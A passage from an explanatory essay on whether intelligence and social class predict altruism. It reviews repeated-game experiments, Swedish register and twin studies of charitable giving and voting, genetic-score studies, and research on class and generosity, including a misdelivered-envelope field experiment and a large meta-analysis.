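The researchers compare this to goal neglect, in which people know a rule, and can repeat it if asked, but fail to apply it. They cite an experiment by Duncan and colleagues in which people saw pairs of letters and numbers. Participants had to read out any letter on the right, then switch to the left when a minus sign appeared. People with lower intelligence scores tended to miss the switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might likewise intend to keep cooperating but take the 2 points when offered them.

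Even rare errors can do a lot of damage to cooperation. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, a pair has a 92% chance of playing four more rounds without an error (0.99⁸). At a 5% error rate, the chance falls to 66%. People who have met defectors are also less likely to cooperate at first with their next partner, so the damage spreads beyond the pair.

If this account is right, ability should matter less in games with no short-term temptation. The researchers tested this with the stag hunt. Two players who both hunt the stag get 48 points each, a player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Once both are hunting the stag, neither can gain by switching, even for one round. Higher and lower scorers both settled on the stag early and stayed with it.

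In another game, the "battle of the sexes", cooperating meant taking turns at getting the larger of two payments. Higher scorers worked this out faster, but once a pair had started taking turns, both groups kept doing so about equally well. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that both players could have 48 points, but either could take 52 and leave the other with 12. This restored the temptation to gain at the other player's expense, and the gap between the groups returned.

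The researchers count any defection after mutual cooperation as an "error" because none of the strategies they identified makes it worthwhile. Spite seems an unlikely motive for these defections, since spiteful players would have had no reason to cooperate first, and the lower scorers at Warwick began by cooperating as often as the higher scorers. It could still explain some of them. A player who betrays a cooperator finishes the round 38 points ahead, which would appeal to someone who wants to beat the other person, and Corgnet and colleagues found more spite among less reflective students.

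### Mixed groups and later work

In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) had 214 people in Heidelberg play the same prisoner's dilemma, half in groups sorted by intelligence score and half in mixed groups. In the first 20 games, groups of higher scorers cooperated about 10 percentage points more than the mixed groups, and groups of lower scorers about 22 points less. Compared with those in sorted groups, lower scorers in mixed groups learned to cooperate sooner and earned more, while higher scorers earned less.

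Higher scorers were also less forgiving in mixed groups. After a partner defected against them, they were less likely to cooperate in the next round than higher scorers who played only with each other. In a model by Proto and colleagues, tougher strategies do better as errors become more common, so being less forgiving may have been a sensible way for higher scorers to protect their own earnings. They may also have done it partly for the partner's good, since a partner who learns to cooperate earns more. The experiment can't distinguish these motives.

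If errors are the main cause, people who choose consistently should cooperate more. Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2025) registered an experiment to test this, *Cognitive Ability, Rationality and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, due to end in January 2026. They planned to sort 256 people into four groups by how rarely their choices contradict one another, then have each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a pilot, cooperation averaged 87.5% in one group and 62.5% in another. The published standard deviations are consistent with only eight people per group, which would mean that seven people cooperated in the first and five in the second, so the pilot is very weak evidence.

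### Repaying a stranger

The truck drivers played a one-shot game in which the first player could send $5 or nothing to the second, who could then send back anything from $0 to $5. The experimenters doubled whatever either player sent. Each driver decided what to do in both roles, including how much to return if the first player sent $5 and how much if the first player sent nothing.

Sending the $5 paid off on average, since second movers who received it returned $3.73, which was doubled to $7.46. Drivers with higher test scores were more likely to send the money and also expected more back. When Burks and colleagues accounted for these expectations and for attitudes to risk, ability still had a positive effect on sending, but the evidence for it was weak.

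The second movers are more interesting because they could gain nothing by returning money, so a selfish one would keep everything. Drivers with higher scores returned more than others after receiving $5, which foresight about this game can't explain. But they returned less than others when the first person had sent nothing, and someone who simply cared more about other people's earnings would have little reason to do that. The pattern looks more like reciprocity, a willingness to repay good treatment and withhold help from people who gave none. Reciprocity isn't the same as self-interest, since it can cost a person money, but it doesn't help people who have nothing to offer first.

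### A test for any study

When a study reports that able people cooperate more, the test is whether a selfish person with foresight would have done the same. Such a person would have cooperated in the repeated games at Warwick and Heidelberg, and would also have sent $5, as some drivers did, if they expected to make a profit. But they would not have returned money, as some drivers did, or contributed in Lohse's one-shot game, as some students did.

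If cooperating could have benefited a selfish player in the long run, the players may still have cared about each other, but the study can't show it. If it couldn't have, foresight can't explain their cooperation, though fairness, habit or mistakes still might.

The test matters most when the other party is weak. Suppose that a partner whom you betray can retaliate only with probability *q*, and otherwise has to go on cooperating while you go on taking *T*. The condition for selfish cooperation becomes

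δ × *q* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a selfish player will exploit anyone whose chance of retaliating is below one half, even if the two are certain to meet again. If *q* is zero, a selfish player never gains by cooperating, however far ahead they look. The other party's ability to reward cooperation also matters. If they have so little to offer that *R* is no better than *P*, the right-hand side rises to at least 1, and a selfish player has no reason to cooperate, even with a partner who always retaliates, unless the two are certain to meet again.

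Partners in the repeated games could all retaliate, so these experiments don't show how people of high ability treat someone who can't. The closest evidence comes from *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, in which Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. More intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. In one version of the battle of the sexes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome that suited them best.

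A selfish person might treat someone powerless well when people who could reward or punish the behavior are watching. Without such an audience, good treatment of infants, animals or people not yet born has to come from some motive other than expecting something in return.

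## Checking real giving and voting, and removing family background

Charitable giving comes closer than a repeated game to showing concern for people who have nothing to offer in return. Donors usually help strangers who will never learn their names or repay them. They also give their own money, whereas players in laboratory games give away a few dollars supplied by the experimenter.

### What people report giving

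Most studies of giving ask people how much they gave, and Elinder and Erixson describe several of these in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*. Bekkers (2006) and Wiepking and Maas (2009) found that people with better verbal skills gave more, and that education didn't fully explain the difference. In Wiepking and Maas's survey, people one standard deviation higher in verbal proficiency donated 18% more. Denny (2003) found that more literate people were more likely to volunteer than less literate people with the same education.

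In 2018 Falk and colleagues published a survey of people in 76 countries, who rated their own maths skills and answered questions about altruism. Those who rated their maths higher scored slightly higher on altruism, with a coefficient of 0.04. Part of this link could be self-regard, since people who think well of themselves may give flattering answers to both kinds of question.

Some surveys find no link. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to charitable behavior?*, a report for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 662 people how many dollars they had donated in the past year and how many hours they had volunteered in the past three months. IQ correlated at 0.01 with dollars and at −0.06 with hours, and neither link was significant even after the researchers accounted for income. With 662 people, chance can shift a correlation by about 0.08 in either direction, so a true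 correlation of 0.15 is unlikely in this group. However, a few very large donors can dominate a correlation with dollar amounts, which could hide a difference in how many people give at all.

All of these surveys rely on memory and honesty. If able people remember their donations better, or have a better idea of what the researcher hopes to hear, they will seem more generous than they are. People also tend to overstate how often they vote.

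### Swedish records of gifts, votes and cars

Elinder and Erixson avoided these problems by using government records. Everyone in Sweden has a personal identity number, so the researchers could match the military test scores of 1.2 million men with tax, election and vehicle registers. The men were born between 1951 and 1979 and took the test at 18 or 19. Military service was compulsory at the time, and more than 90% of men in each birth year took the test. It covered logic, verbal ability, spatial ability and technical comprehension. Higher scorers got more attractive positions in the army, so most men had a reason to try. The army converted the results to a scale from 1 to 9, on which 5 corresponds to an IQ of about 100 and 9 to an IQ above 126.

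The records of giving cover 2012 to 2015, when Swedes who gave at least 2,000 kronor (about $200) a year to approved charities could get a quarter back in tax, up to a limit. They only had to give the charity their identity number, and the charity reported every gift of 200 kronor or more to the tax agency. Elinder and Erixson counted a man as a donor if he had at least one reported gift in those four years.

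To measure voting, they used the electoral rolls from the 2009 European Parliament election, which covered about 857,000 of the men. They also checked whether anyone in a man's household had owned a car that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity between 2007 and 2015.

Men with higher scores were more likely to do all three, and the share rose at every step of the nine-point scale. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* gives the percentage increases from the final version of the study, which Elinder and Erixson published in 2025. The other figures in the table come from their working paper or are derived from it.

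| | Share of all men | Increase for one standard deviation in ability | The same in percentage points | Highest scorers compared with lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 17% | 40% | 7.1 | More than 5 times as likely |
| Voted | 43% | 31% | 12.8 | More than 3 times as likely |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 12% | 14% | 1.7 | Almost twice as likely |

The registers also include about 3,200 women who volunteered for military service. Women one standard deviation higher in ability were 6.8 percentage points more likely to give and 8.9 points more likely to vote, but not clearly more likely to have an eco-friendly car. The difference in giving is nearly the same as for men in percentage points, but it is a relative increase of only 22% because about 31% of these women gave. Few women enlisted at the time, so these volunteers may not be typical.

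Scores on the logic and verbal sections predicted all three behaviours better than scores on the other two. Elinder and Erixson conclude that general intelligence matters more than any specific skill, because the logic section measures it best. The test may not support this distinction. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, report that the version used from 1980 to 1993 measured general ability well but couldn't reliably separate specific abilities.

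### From percentages to correlations

An increase of 40% sounds large, but it starts from a low base. To compare it with the laboratory results, you can turn the slope into a correlation by dividing it by the standard deviation of the outcome. When a share *p* of people do something and the rest don't, that standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For giving, the correlation is

*r* = 0.071 / √(0.17 × 0.83) ≈ 0.071 / 0.38 ≈ 0.19.

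The same calculation gives about 0.26 for voting and 0.05 for cars. Ability therefore accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in whether men gave, 7% in whether they voted and almost none in their cars. Among men one standard deviation above average in ability, roughly 24% gave and 56% voted, compared with 10% and 30% among those one standard deviation below average.

These correlations may understate the link between ability and generosity, because a yes-or-no record does not distinguish someone who gave 200 kronor once from someone who gives thousands every year. Suppose generosity follows a bell-shaped curve and a man donates if his generosity is above a certain point. The correlation between ability and generosity is then the slope divided by the height of the standard normal curve at that point. With 17% of men above it, the height is about 0.26 and the correlation is about 0.28.

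Both figures are far more precise than any from the dictator games, because sampling error is small with over a million men. But both could still have nothing to do with an effect of ability on giving.

### Comparing twins

Upbringing is the obvious confounder, since parents who read to their sons and donate to charity may raise boys who both test well and give.

Elinder and Erixson tried to remove the influence of family by comparing twin brothers. In their model, the behaviour *y* of twin *i* in pair *j* is

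*y*ᵢⱼ = α + β*C*ᵢⱼ + γ*P*ᵢⱼ + δⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

*C* is the twin's ability and *P* is a personality rating based on an army psychologist's assessment. The term δ stands for everything the twins have in common that affects the behaviour, such as their parents, home and neighbourhood, while ε covers everything else. Subtracting one twin from the other gives

*y*₁ⱼ − *y*₂ⱼ = β(*C*₁ⱼ − *C*₂ⱼ) + γ(*P*₁ⱼ − *P*₂ⱼ) + (ε₁ⱼ − ε₂ⱼ).

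Because δ is the same for both twins, it disappears. The slope β now measures how much more likely the higher-scoring twin is to give than his brother, for each standard deviation of difference in their scores. Only pairs with different scores help estimate β, but about 70% of pairs differed by at least one point on the nine-point scale.

The personality rating covers emotional stability, sociability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Its correlation with ability was 0.38, so if the researchers had left it out, they might have mistaken an effect of personality for an effect of ability. But among twins, the rating didn't predict any of the three behaviours once the researchers controlled for ability.

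The table shows the working paper's results, in percentage points per standard deviation of ability. The twin figures come from 5,890 pairs for giving but only about 4,100 for voting, because the voting records left out the older men.

| | All men | Twins, ignoring pairs | Twins compared with their brothers | Fall among twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 7.1 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 38% |
| Voted | 12.8 | 12.9 | 4.8 | 63% |

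Comparing brothers reduces the slope between cognitive ability and giving by over a third, and the slope between ability and voting by nearly two-thirds. The remaining slopes are equivalent to correlations of about 0.12 for giving and 0.10 for voting. Ability is more strongly related to voting than to giving before the comparison between brothers, but not after it.

The final version used 5,786 twin pairs. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that higher-scoring twins were still more likely to vote and donate, but the difference in eco-friendly cars was no longer statistically significant. Shared background explained about half of the original links between intelligence and these behaviors. Adult income did not account for the rest, though education explained part of it.

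Another Swedish study casts some doubt on the idea that education matters because schools teach people to care about society. Elinder (2019), in *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, describes a school reform in the 1950s and 1960s that lengthened basic schooling and put more emphasis on good citizenship. The reform doesn't seem to have made pupils more generous to charities or more likely to vote as adults. University may have effects that longer basic schooling doesn't.

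### Errors in the test

Measurement error can lower the slope in a twin comparison even if family background plays no part. Some of the difference between two people's test scores is error, for example because one of them slept badly or guessed well. Twins share much of their ability but not these errors, so error makes up a larger share of the difference between twins than of the difference between strangers.

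Frisell and colleagues explain how to estimate the effect of this. Let λ be the share of the variation in scores that reflects true ability, and let *r* be the correlation between brothers' scores. Even if family background plays no part, comparing brothers will shrink the slope to a proportion

(λ − *r*) / (λ(1 − *r*))

of its usual size. From repeated tests of conscripts, they estimate that λ is between 0.8 and 0.9. Suppose twins' scores correlate at 0.7. Error alone would then reduce the slope for giving from 7.6 points to 5.6 if λ is 0.9, and to 3.2 if it is 0.8. The actual figure of 4.7 lies between the two, so test error could explain the entire fall. For voting, error alone would reduce the slope from 12.9 points to between 9.6 and 5.4. The actual figure is 4.8, which suggests that upbringing really does explain some of the link between ability and voting.

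Elinder and Erixson say that correcting for test error barely changed their twin results. That is hard to reconcile with this calculation unless the test was more accurate, or the twins' scores less alike, than assumed here. If they under-corrected, the true effect of ability on giving would be larger than 4.7 points.

### Other differences between twins

A twin comparison can also exaggerate the effect of ability. The Swedish registers don't distinguish identical twins from fraternal ones. Elinder and Erixson counted two men as twins if they had the same parents and were born in the same quarter of the same year. Fraternal twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so a gene that increases both ability and generosity could still make the higher-scoring twin more generous.

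Comparing only identical twins would largely solve this problem. In *Preferences and skills*, Sandewall (2009) studied 1,780 identical twins and found that differences in measured IQ between twins predicted differences in their schooling and income. A similar study of donations should therefore be possible.

Even identical twins can differ because of an illness, an accident or the friends they make, and Frisell and colleagues point out that comparing brothers can give such influences more weight. If twins' scores correlate at 0.7, only 30% of the variation in ability lies within pairs. Suppose a childhood illness that strikes only one twin at a time accounts for 3% of the variation in ability in the whole population. It then accounts for 10% of the variation within pairs. If the illness also makes people less likely to give or vote, it will distort a comparison between twins more than one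 between strangers.

Personality could have the same effect. Twins may resemble each other less in empathy or patience than in ability, and the army's psychologists didn't rate either trait directly. Elinder and Erixson acknowledge that they could not measure empathy.

### Whether the records measure concern

Even if ability does cause more giving and voting, it might do so without making anyone care more. Let *B* be the benefit of an act to others, *c* its cost to you in money, time and effort, and α the weight you put on other people's welfare. You act if

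α*B* > *c*.

Ability could increase α, which would make people more altruistic. It could also reduce *c*, for example by making it easier to find a trustworthy charity or understand what a party stands for. We couldn't tell these two effects apart from the registers.

Vaccination is an example of ability making it easier to help others. In another Swedish study that Elinder describes, men with higher scores were more likely than their twin brothers to get vaccinated against Covid-19, which protects other people as well as oneself. But the gap between people of higher and lower ability almost completely disappeared when people received an appointment instead of having to book one. Much of the difference must therefore have come from the effort of booking rather than from concern for others.

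Voting takes time, and a single vote almost never changes the result, so a selfish person has little reason to vote. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argued in 2007 that concern for others can make voting rational. Suppose your vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $100 to each of ten million people. Your vote is then worth a thousandth of a cent to you if you care only about yourself, but $100 if you care about everyone equally.

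People also vote because they enjoy politics, feel obliged to vote, or want to help their own group. The electoral rolls don't show which party they chose, so a man who votes for lower taxes on himself counts the same as one who votes for more foreign aid.

The choice of election matters too. Dawes, Okbay and colleagues (2021), in *A polygenic score for educational attainment partially predicts voter turnout*, used a score that adds up many small genetic differences associated with staying longer in education. People with higher scores voted more often, and the link was strongest in American midterm elections and Swedish elections to the European Parliament. Media and parties pay less attention to these elections, so voters have to find out more for themselves. Elinder and Erixson also found positive links in other elections, but their main result comes from the kind of election where understanding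 politics probably matters most.

Owning an eco-friendly car is even weaker evidence of altruism. Elinder and Erixson compare buying one to contributing in a public goods game, because it usually costs more than a similar conventional car and pollutes less. But the buyer may also want to save on fuel or impress the neighbours, and a man counts as an owner in the register even if his wife chose the car.

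Donations fit the economists' definition of altruism best, because the donor loses money and somebody else gains it. But the tax register covers only 47% of the money that the approved charities received. The rest came from bequests, organisations, and small or anonymous gifts. Donations didn't jump when the tax reduction began in 2012, and they didn't cluster at the 2,000-kronor threshold, which suggests, as Elinder and Erixson argue, that the reduction had little influence on giving. Even so, donors of some abilities may have been more likely than others to hand over their identity numbers. Cash put in a collecting tin doesn't appear in the register, although an anonymous gift is better evidence of altruism than one that earns a tax reduction.

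### Asking about altruism directly

Elinder and Erixson also had survey answers from 581 men who had taken the military test. Men one standard deviation higher in ability rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations higher in altruism, which supports the view that ability goes with greater concern for others and doesn't just make it easier to act on that concern. With a sample this size, the true figure probably lies between about 0.07 and 0.23. They weren't allowed to link the survey to the registers, so they couldn't check whether the men who called themselves altruistic gave more.

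The survey included the maths question from the 76-country study, so it also shows how much self-rated ability can mislead. Self-rated maths ability correlated at only 0.40 with the military test. If it were linked to altruism only because it reflects tested ability, its correlation with altruism should be about 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06. The actual correlation was 0.11. The sample is too small to be sure, but the excess is what you would expect if some people rate themselves highly on everything.

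Elinder and Erixson suggest that their figure is higher than Falk and colleagues' 0.04 partly because self-rated maths is a poor measure of intelligence. That can't be the main reason, since the same question gave 0.11 in Sweden. Part of the gap may come from the units, because people rated their maths from 0 to 10, and a coefficient per point on that scale would be much smaller than one per standard deviation.

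### Genetic scores and informal help

The Swedish registers record only formal acts, so they miss informal help such as driving a neighbour to hospital every week. Elinder and Erixson accept that less intelligent people may be just as helpful, or more so, in ways the registers don't record. Two studies based on genetic scores give some idea of whether this is true.

To build a genetic score, researchers first look for places in the genome where people with different versions tend to differ in schooling or test results. At each place *k*, a person has *x*ₖ copies of the less common version, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The score is

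*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …,

where each weight *w*ₖ comes from the link between that version and schooling or test results in a very large sample. With weights of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, a person with 2, 1 and 0 copies would score 0.03. Real scores add up a great many such terms.

A person's genes are fixed at conception, so neither their schooling nor their giving can affect their genetic score. Upbringing can still confound the results, because parents who pass on genes linked to education also tend to provide a more educated home. Comparing siblings helps, because chance largely determines which sibling inherits which version of a gene.

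*Learning to give* (2026) used this method with participants in the US Wisconsin Longitudinal Study and their siblings. People with a higher genetic score for education were more likely to donate blood, give to charity and volunteer. The score explained about 2% of the variation in these activities (a correlation of about 0.14). The link became much weaker once the researchers accounted for people's actual education. The score had no clear link with informal helping.

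In the Wisconsin study, family influences that siblings shared did not affect the link between cognitive performance and formal giving and helping. This fits the possibility that test error caused the fall in the Swedish twins' slope for giving. Shared influences did account for about a quarter of the link between education and formal giving and helping.

In *Genes, Cognitive Skills, and Preferences*, Graeber, Maneein and Schröder (2026) used a genetic score for cognitive ability itself to study about 2,300 people in Germany. People with higher scores were more trusting, less inclined to take revenge, and a little more likely to lend money and belongings to friends. But they weren't more likely to help their friends, and they scored no higher on the study's measure of altruism, which was how much importance they attached to "being there for others". Lending is weak evidence of altruism, because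 lenders normally expect to get back what they lent.

The result for altruism is weaker evidence against a link with ability than it seems. In other samples the genetic score explains about 11% of the variation in ability tests, so it correlates with ability at about 0.33. If ability correlates with altruism at 0.15, as in the Swedish survey, the genetic score should correlate with altruism at only about 0.33 × 0.15 = 0.05. Graeber and colleagues' estimate was 0.016, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so they could easily have missed a link that small. They also had too few siblings to make comparisons within families, so they had to account for family background using the parents' education, jobs and separation.

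In both countries, the link with informal help was absent or too weak to detect. People who have spent longer in education may find charities and blood banks easier to deal with, and these organizations may ask them for help more often. Education should matter less for informal help, such as helping a friend move house. The registers may therefore overstate the link between cognitive ability and helping others overall.

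### Violent crime

Elinder and Erixson cite research on crime as a reason to doubt that less able people make up for their lower donations in other ways. The best evidence on this comes from Frisell and colleagues, who compared military test scores with convictions for violent crime among 700,514 Swedish men born between 1961 and 1975. Among the brothers in the study, men with a violent conviction averaged 3.8 on the nine-point scale, while the others averaged 5.2.

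Their model gives the probability of a conviction as Φ(*a* − *b* × score), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Among full brothers, 6.6% had a conviction and *b* was 0.19. A man with an average score therefore had about a 5.5% chance of a conviction, and a man two points lower had about 11%. When Frisell and colleagues compared brothers with each other, *b* fell to 0.10, which would put the lower-scoring man's chance at about 8%.

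They then compared different kinds of brothers to find out why the link fell. The last column shows the value of *b* they would expect if test error were the only reason.

| | All men in the group | Compared with their brothers | Expected from test error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers raised apart | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised together | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Full brothers | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.14–0.17 |

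Error can explain the small fall among half-brothers raised apart but not the larger falls among brothers who grew up together. Something in the home therefore seems to affect both test scores and violence. Frisell and colleagues suggest parenting, including neglect or abuse. Yet when they used ordinary statistical controls for family income, single motherhood and town size, *b* among full brothers fell only from 0.19 to 0.18. Researchers who control for parents' income in a survey of giving, and say they have removed family background, may likewise have removed very little of it.

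Even among brothers, men with lower cognitive ability were more likely to have a violent conviction. Some of that difference could arise because they are easier to catch or do worse in court. A selfish man with foresight would also avoid violence to stay out of prison, so the difference may reflect planning and self-control more than concern for victims.

Low crime among able men is also weak evidence that they help their neighbours more. A man can avoid violence without helping anyone or giving anything away, and most men in every group had no violent conviction. The studies in Wisconsin and Germany that measured informal help directly found no sign that people with higher genetic scores helped more.

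## Removing the effect of wealth and status

Most studies of ability and altruism have no twins to compare, so researchers control statistically for social class, measured by income, education, occupation or people's own rating of their standing. Whether this helps depends on which class is measured, the one people grew up in or the one they reached as adults.

### Childhood class and adult income

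Childhood social class is a confounder, because it precedes both traits and seems to affect them. Falk, Kosse and colleagues (2019), in *Socio-Economic Status and Inequalities in Children's IQ and Economic Preferences*, tested 435 German children at about age 8 and again at about 9. They counted a family as low-status if neither parent had qualified for university or if its income was below the 30th percentile. Children from the other families scored about 0.65 standard deviations higher in IQ, or nearly 10 points. In games played for toys, they were also more altruistic, more patient and less willing to take risks, with gaps of 0.21 to 0.35 standard deviations.

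Falk and colleagues attribute most of these gaps to the mothers' traits and to how much parents invested in their children. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2017), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, also found that children's prosociality was related to their mothers' attitudes and to how much mother and child did together. The gap in test scores lasts into adulthood. The University of Southern Denmark's *Childhood adversity is linked to cognitive ability* (2026) describes a study of more than 360,000 young Danish men, in which those who grew up with poverty, illness or instability in the family scored lower on their conscription test.

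Adult income comes after ability and is mostly a mediator. Suppose that a person one standard deviation higher in ability earns 0.3 standard deviations more, that each standard deviation of income increases giving by 0.2, and that ability increases giving by another 0.1 in other ways. The total effect of ability is then

0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16.

If you compare only people with equal incomes, you find 0.10. The larger figure tells you how much more an abler person gives. The smaller one is closer to what we want to know about concern for others, because it leaves out the part that comes from having more to spare. (In Sweden the choice mattered little, since adult income explained hardly any of the link between ability and giving.)

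Controlling for income can also create a false link between ability and giving. If two people earn the same, the less able one probably has some other advantage, such as ambition. Suppose that ambition is unrelated to ability, increases income by 0.5 and reduces giving by 0.2, while ability has no effect on giving. Among people with equal incomes, the more able will be less ambitious on average and so will give more. If the link between ability and income is again 0.3, ability will appear to increase giving by about 0.03.

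The worst choice is to control for adult income but not for the parents' class. The estimate then leaves out the part of ability's effect on altruism that comes through income, and still includes much of the effect of upbringing.

### The claim that poorer people are more generous

Psychologists and economists disagree about whether higher- or lower-class people are more generous. Piff, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Having less, giving more*, argued that people with little money depend more on others and so become more attentive to their welfare. Across four studies, lower-class people gave a stranger more points in a dictator game, thought people should donate a larger share of their salary, trusted a partner with more points, and gave more help to a participant who arrived late. Piff and colleagues attributed the difference to compassion and a stronger commitment to equality.

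The four studies each had between about 80 and 155 people. If the true correlation between class and generosity were −0.2, a study of 115 people would detect it about 57% of the time, and four such studies would all detect it only about 11% of the time. Four positive results out of four are therefore a little suspicious, because less successful studies or analyses may have gone unpublished. The psychologist Gregory Francis made a similar calculation for a later paper by Piff's group on class and unethical behaviour, and estimated the chance of getting its seven positive results at 2%. Two attempts to replicate that later paper failed.

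In *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) analyzed national surveys with thousands of respondents. In both Germany and the United States, households one standard deviation higher in class had about twice the odds of donating to charity. Higher-class people also volunteered more, said they helped more often in everyday situations, and were more trusting and trustworthy in a game with a stranger. However, most of these results are self-reported.

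### Amount, share of income and felt cost

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure giving. Richer people give larger amounts. The share of income given is a fairer measure, but the results depend heavily on whether researchers include people who gave nothing.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Households in the survey | 9,363 | 32,090 |
| Gave to charity | 54% | 44% |
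| Share of income given, all households | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| Change in share per standard deviation of class, donors only | None | −0.23 points |
| Change in share per standard deviation of class, all households | +0.16 points | +0.08 points |

The changes apply to households of about average class, because the relationship was curved. Among German donors, for example, the lowest- and highest-class households gave a larger share than those in the middle.

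Korndörfer and colleagues cite American figures for 2007 in which donors in the lower income groups gave 4.3% of their income and donors in the highest group gave 2.1%. These figures leave out households that gave nothing. If, for example, a fifth of the poorer households and two-thirds of the richer ones donated, the average across all households would have been about 0.9% for the poorer group and 1.4% for the richer. Poorer donors can therefore give a larger share of their income than richer donors even when poorer people as a whole give a smaller share.

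Neither measure tells you how much the donor felt the loss. Suppose that necessities cost everyone €15,000 a year, and that satisfaction depends on the logarithm of what is left. A person with income *y* who gives away *g* then loses

ln(*y* − 15,000) − ln(*y* − 15,000 − *g*) ≈ *g*/(*y* − 15,000).

| Income | Gift | Share of income | Share of what is left after necessities |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | €200 | 1% | 4% |
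| €80,000 | €1,600 | 2% | 2.5% |

The richer donor gives eight times as much money and twice the share of income, but the poorer donor makes the greater sacrifice. Giving the last euro also lowers the poorer donor's satisfaction about 13 times as much as it lowers the richer donor's. If both gifts do the same good per euro, the poorer donor puts far more weight on other people's welfare.

Whether richer or poorer people appear more generous can depend on whether giving is measured in money or as a share of what they have. In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026) gave 958 Americans either $2 or 50 cents to divide with a partner. Those with $2 shared 68 cents on average, more than three times the 20 cents shared by those with 50 cents, but this was a smaller share of their money (34% against 40%).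 Half of the participants played an ultimatum game, in which even a selfish player has reason to share. In the dictator game, players with $2 gave 55 cents, or 27.5%. The paper reports the average for players with 50 cents as 12 cents in one place and 15 in another, or 24% and 30%, so it isn't clear which group gave the larger share.

### Misdelivered envelopes

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, tested a kind act that takes rich and poor people nearly the same effort. They deliberately misdelivered envelopes to 180 of the wealthier households in a Dutch city, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 of the poorest, with about €27,000. Each envelope carried a stamp, a postmark and another person's address. Residents could read a postcard through the paper, written by a grandfather to his grandson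 Joost. They could also see either a banknote or a transfer card that only Joost could use. They could help Joost by putting the envelope back in the post, and they didn't know that it was an experiment.

| | Wealthy households | Poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Returned the transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Returned the cash | 77% | 28% |
| Returned either | 81% | 38% |

The cash condition is the weakest measure of concern for others, since €20 is worth more to a poor household. Households had nothing to gain by keeping an envelope with the transfer card, and wealthy households still returned far more of these than poor households did.

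Money worries seem to explain part of the gap. Poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return an envelope with each week after payday, while wealthy households showed no such trend. But immediately after payday, the gap was still about 31 percentage points for envelopes containing transfer cards.

Andreoni and colleagues checked several more mundane explanations. They posted 85 envelopes normally and 84 arrived, so postal workers weren't keeping them. Nearly nine in ten social-housing tenants they surveyed knew how to return a misdelivered letter. Poor households were not much more likely to help when the postcard described Joost as short of money and waiting for social housing. The researchers then offered other households €20 to post an envelope, and 60% of poor households and 69% of wealthy ones did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Poor households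 were evidently able to post a letter when they had a reason to.

Even if the two groups lay four standard deviations apart in class, a gap between 81% and 38% would correspond to a correlation of nearly 0.3. That is surprisingly strong, and it comes from one kind of act in one city. The wealthy households also differed in education and probably in ability, so we can't tell from the experiment whether wealth itself made the difference. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, a study of lost and misdelivered letters in city suburbs, suggests it may not have. Return rates there depended on residents' education and occupations, but not consistently on their economic resources.

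### What 471 studies found

*Social class and prosociality* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined 471 studies of 2.3 million people in 60 societies. The overall correlation between class and prosociality was 0.065, with a margin of error of 0.01. At that strength, about 52% of people above the median in class would also be above the median in prosociality. The correlation was similar for objective indicators of class (0.066) and people's sense of their own rank (0.063). It varied more with the setting and the kind of act.

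| | Correlation with class | | Correlation with class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.061 | Education | 0.072 |
| Occupation | 0.062 | Own rating of class | 0.055 |
| Acts | 0.079 | Intentions | 0.039 |
| In public | 0.065 | In private | 0.016 |
| Acts that people reported | 0.104 | Acts that researchers observed | 0.016 |
| Towards organisations | 0.082 | Towards strangers | 0.015 |

These results do not support Piff and colleagues, but they don't show that higher-class people care more either. The link almost disappears when nobody is watching, when researchers observe the act directly, and when the beneficiary is a stranger. Wu (2025), in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, suggests that the classes may have similar goals and differ mainly in their ability to act on them. Higher-class people may also care more about the reputation that public generosity brings.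 However, only a few studies looked at private settings, and the Dutch envelope study, which was private, found a large gap.

Stark and colleagues reanalysed part of the same data, keeping only objective measures of class and actual behaviour. That left 245 studies of about 680,000 people. They sorted the acts by whether they cost money and whether the helper dealt directly with the person in need. When there was no direct contact, the correlation with class was 0.12 for acts that cost money, such as donations, and 0.08 for acts that took time, such as formal volunteering. When helper and recipient met, it was only about 0.02, whether or not the help cost money.

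This resembles the pattern in Wisconsin, where genetic scores predicted formal giving but not informal help. Stark and colleagues also found it within a single country when they analysed a German survey. Higher-class people donated a larger share of their income (a correlation of 0.18) but spent slightly less time looking after people who needed care (−0.02).

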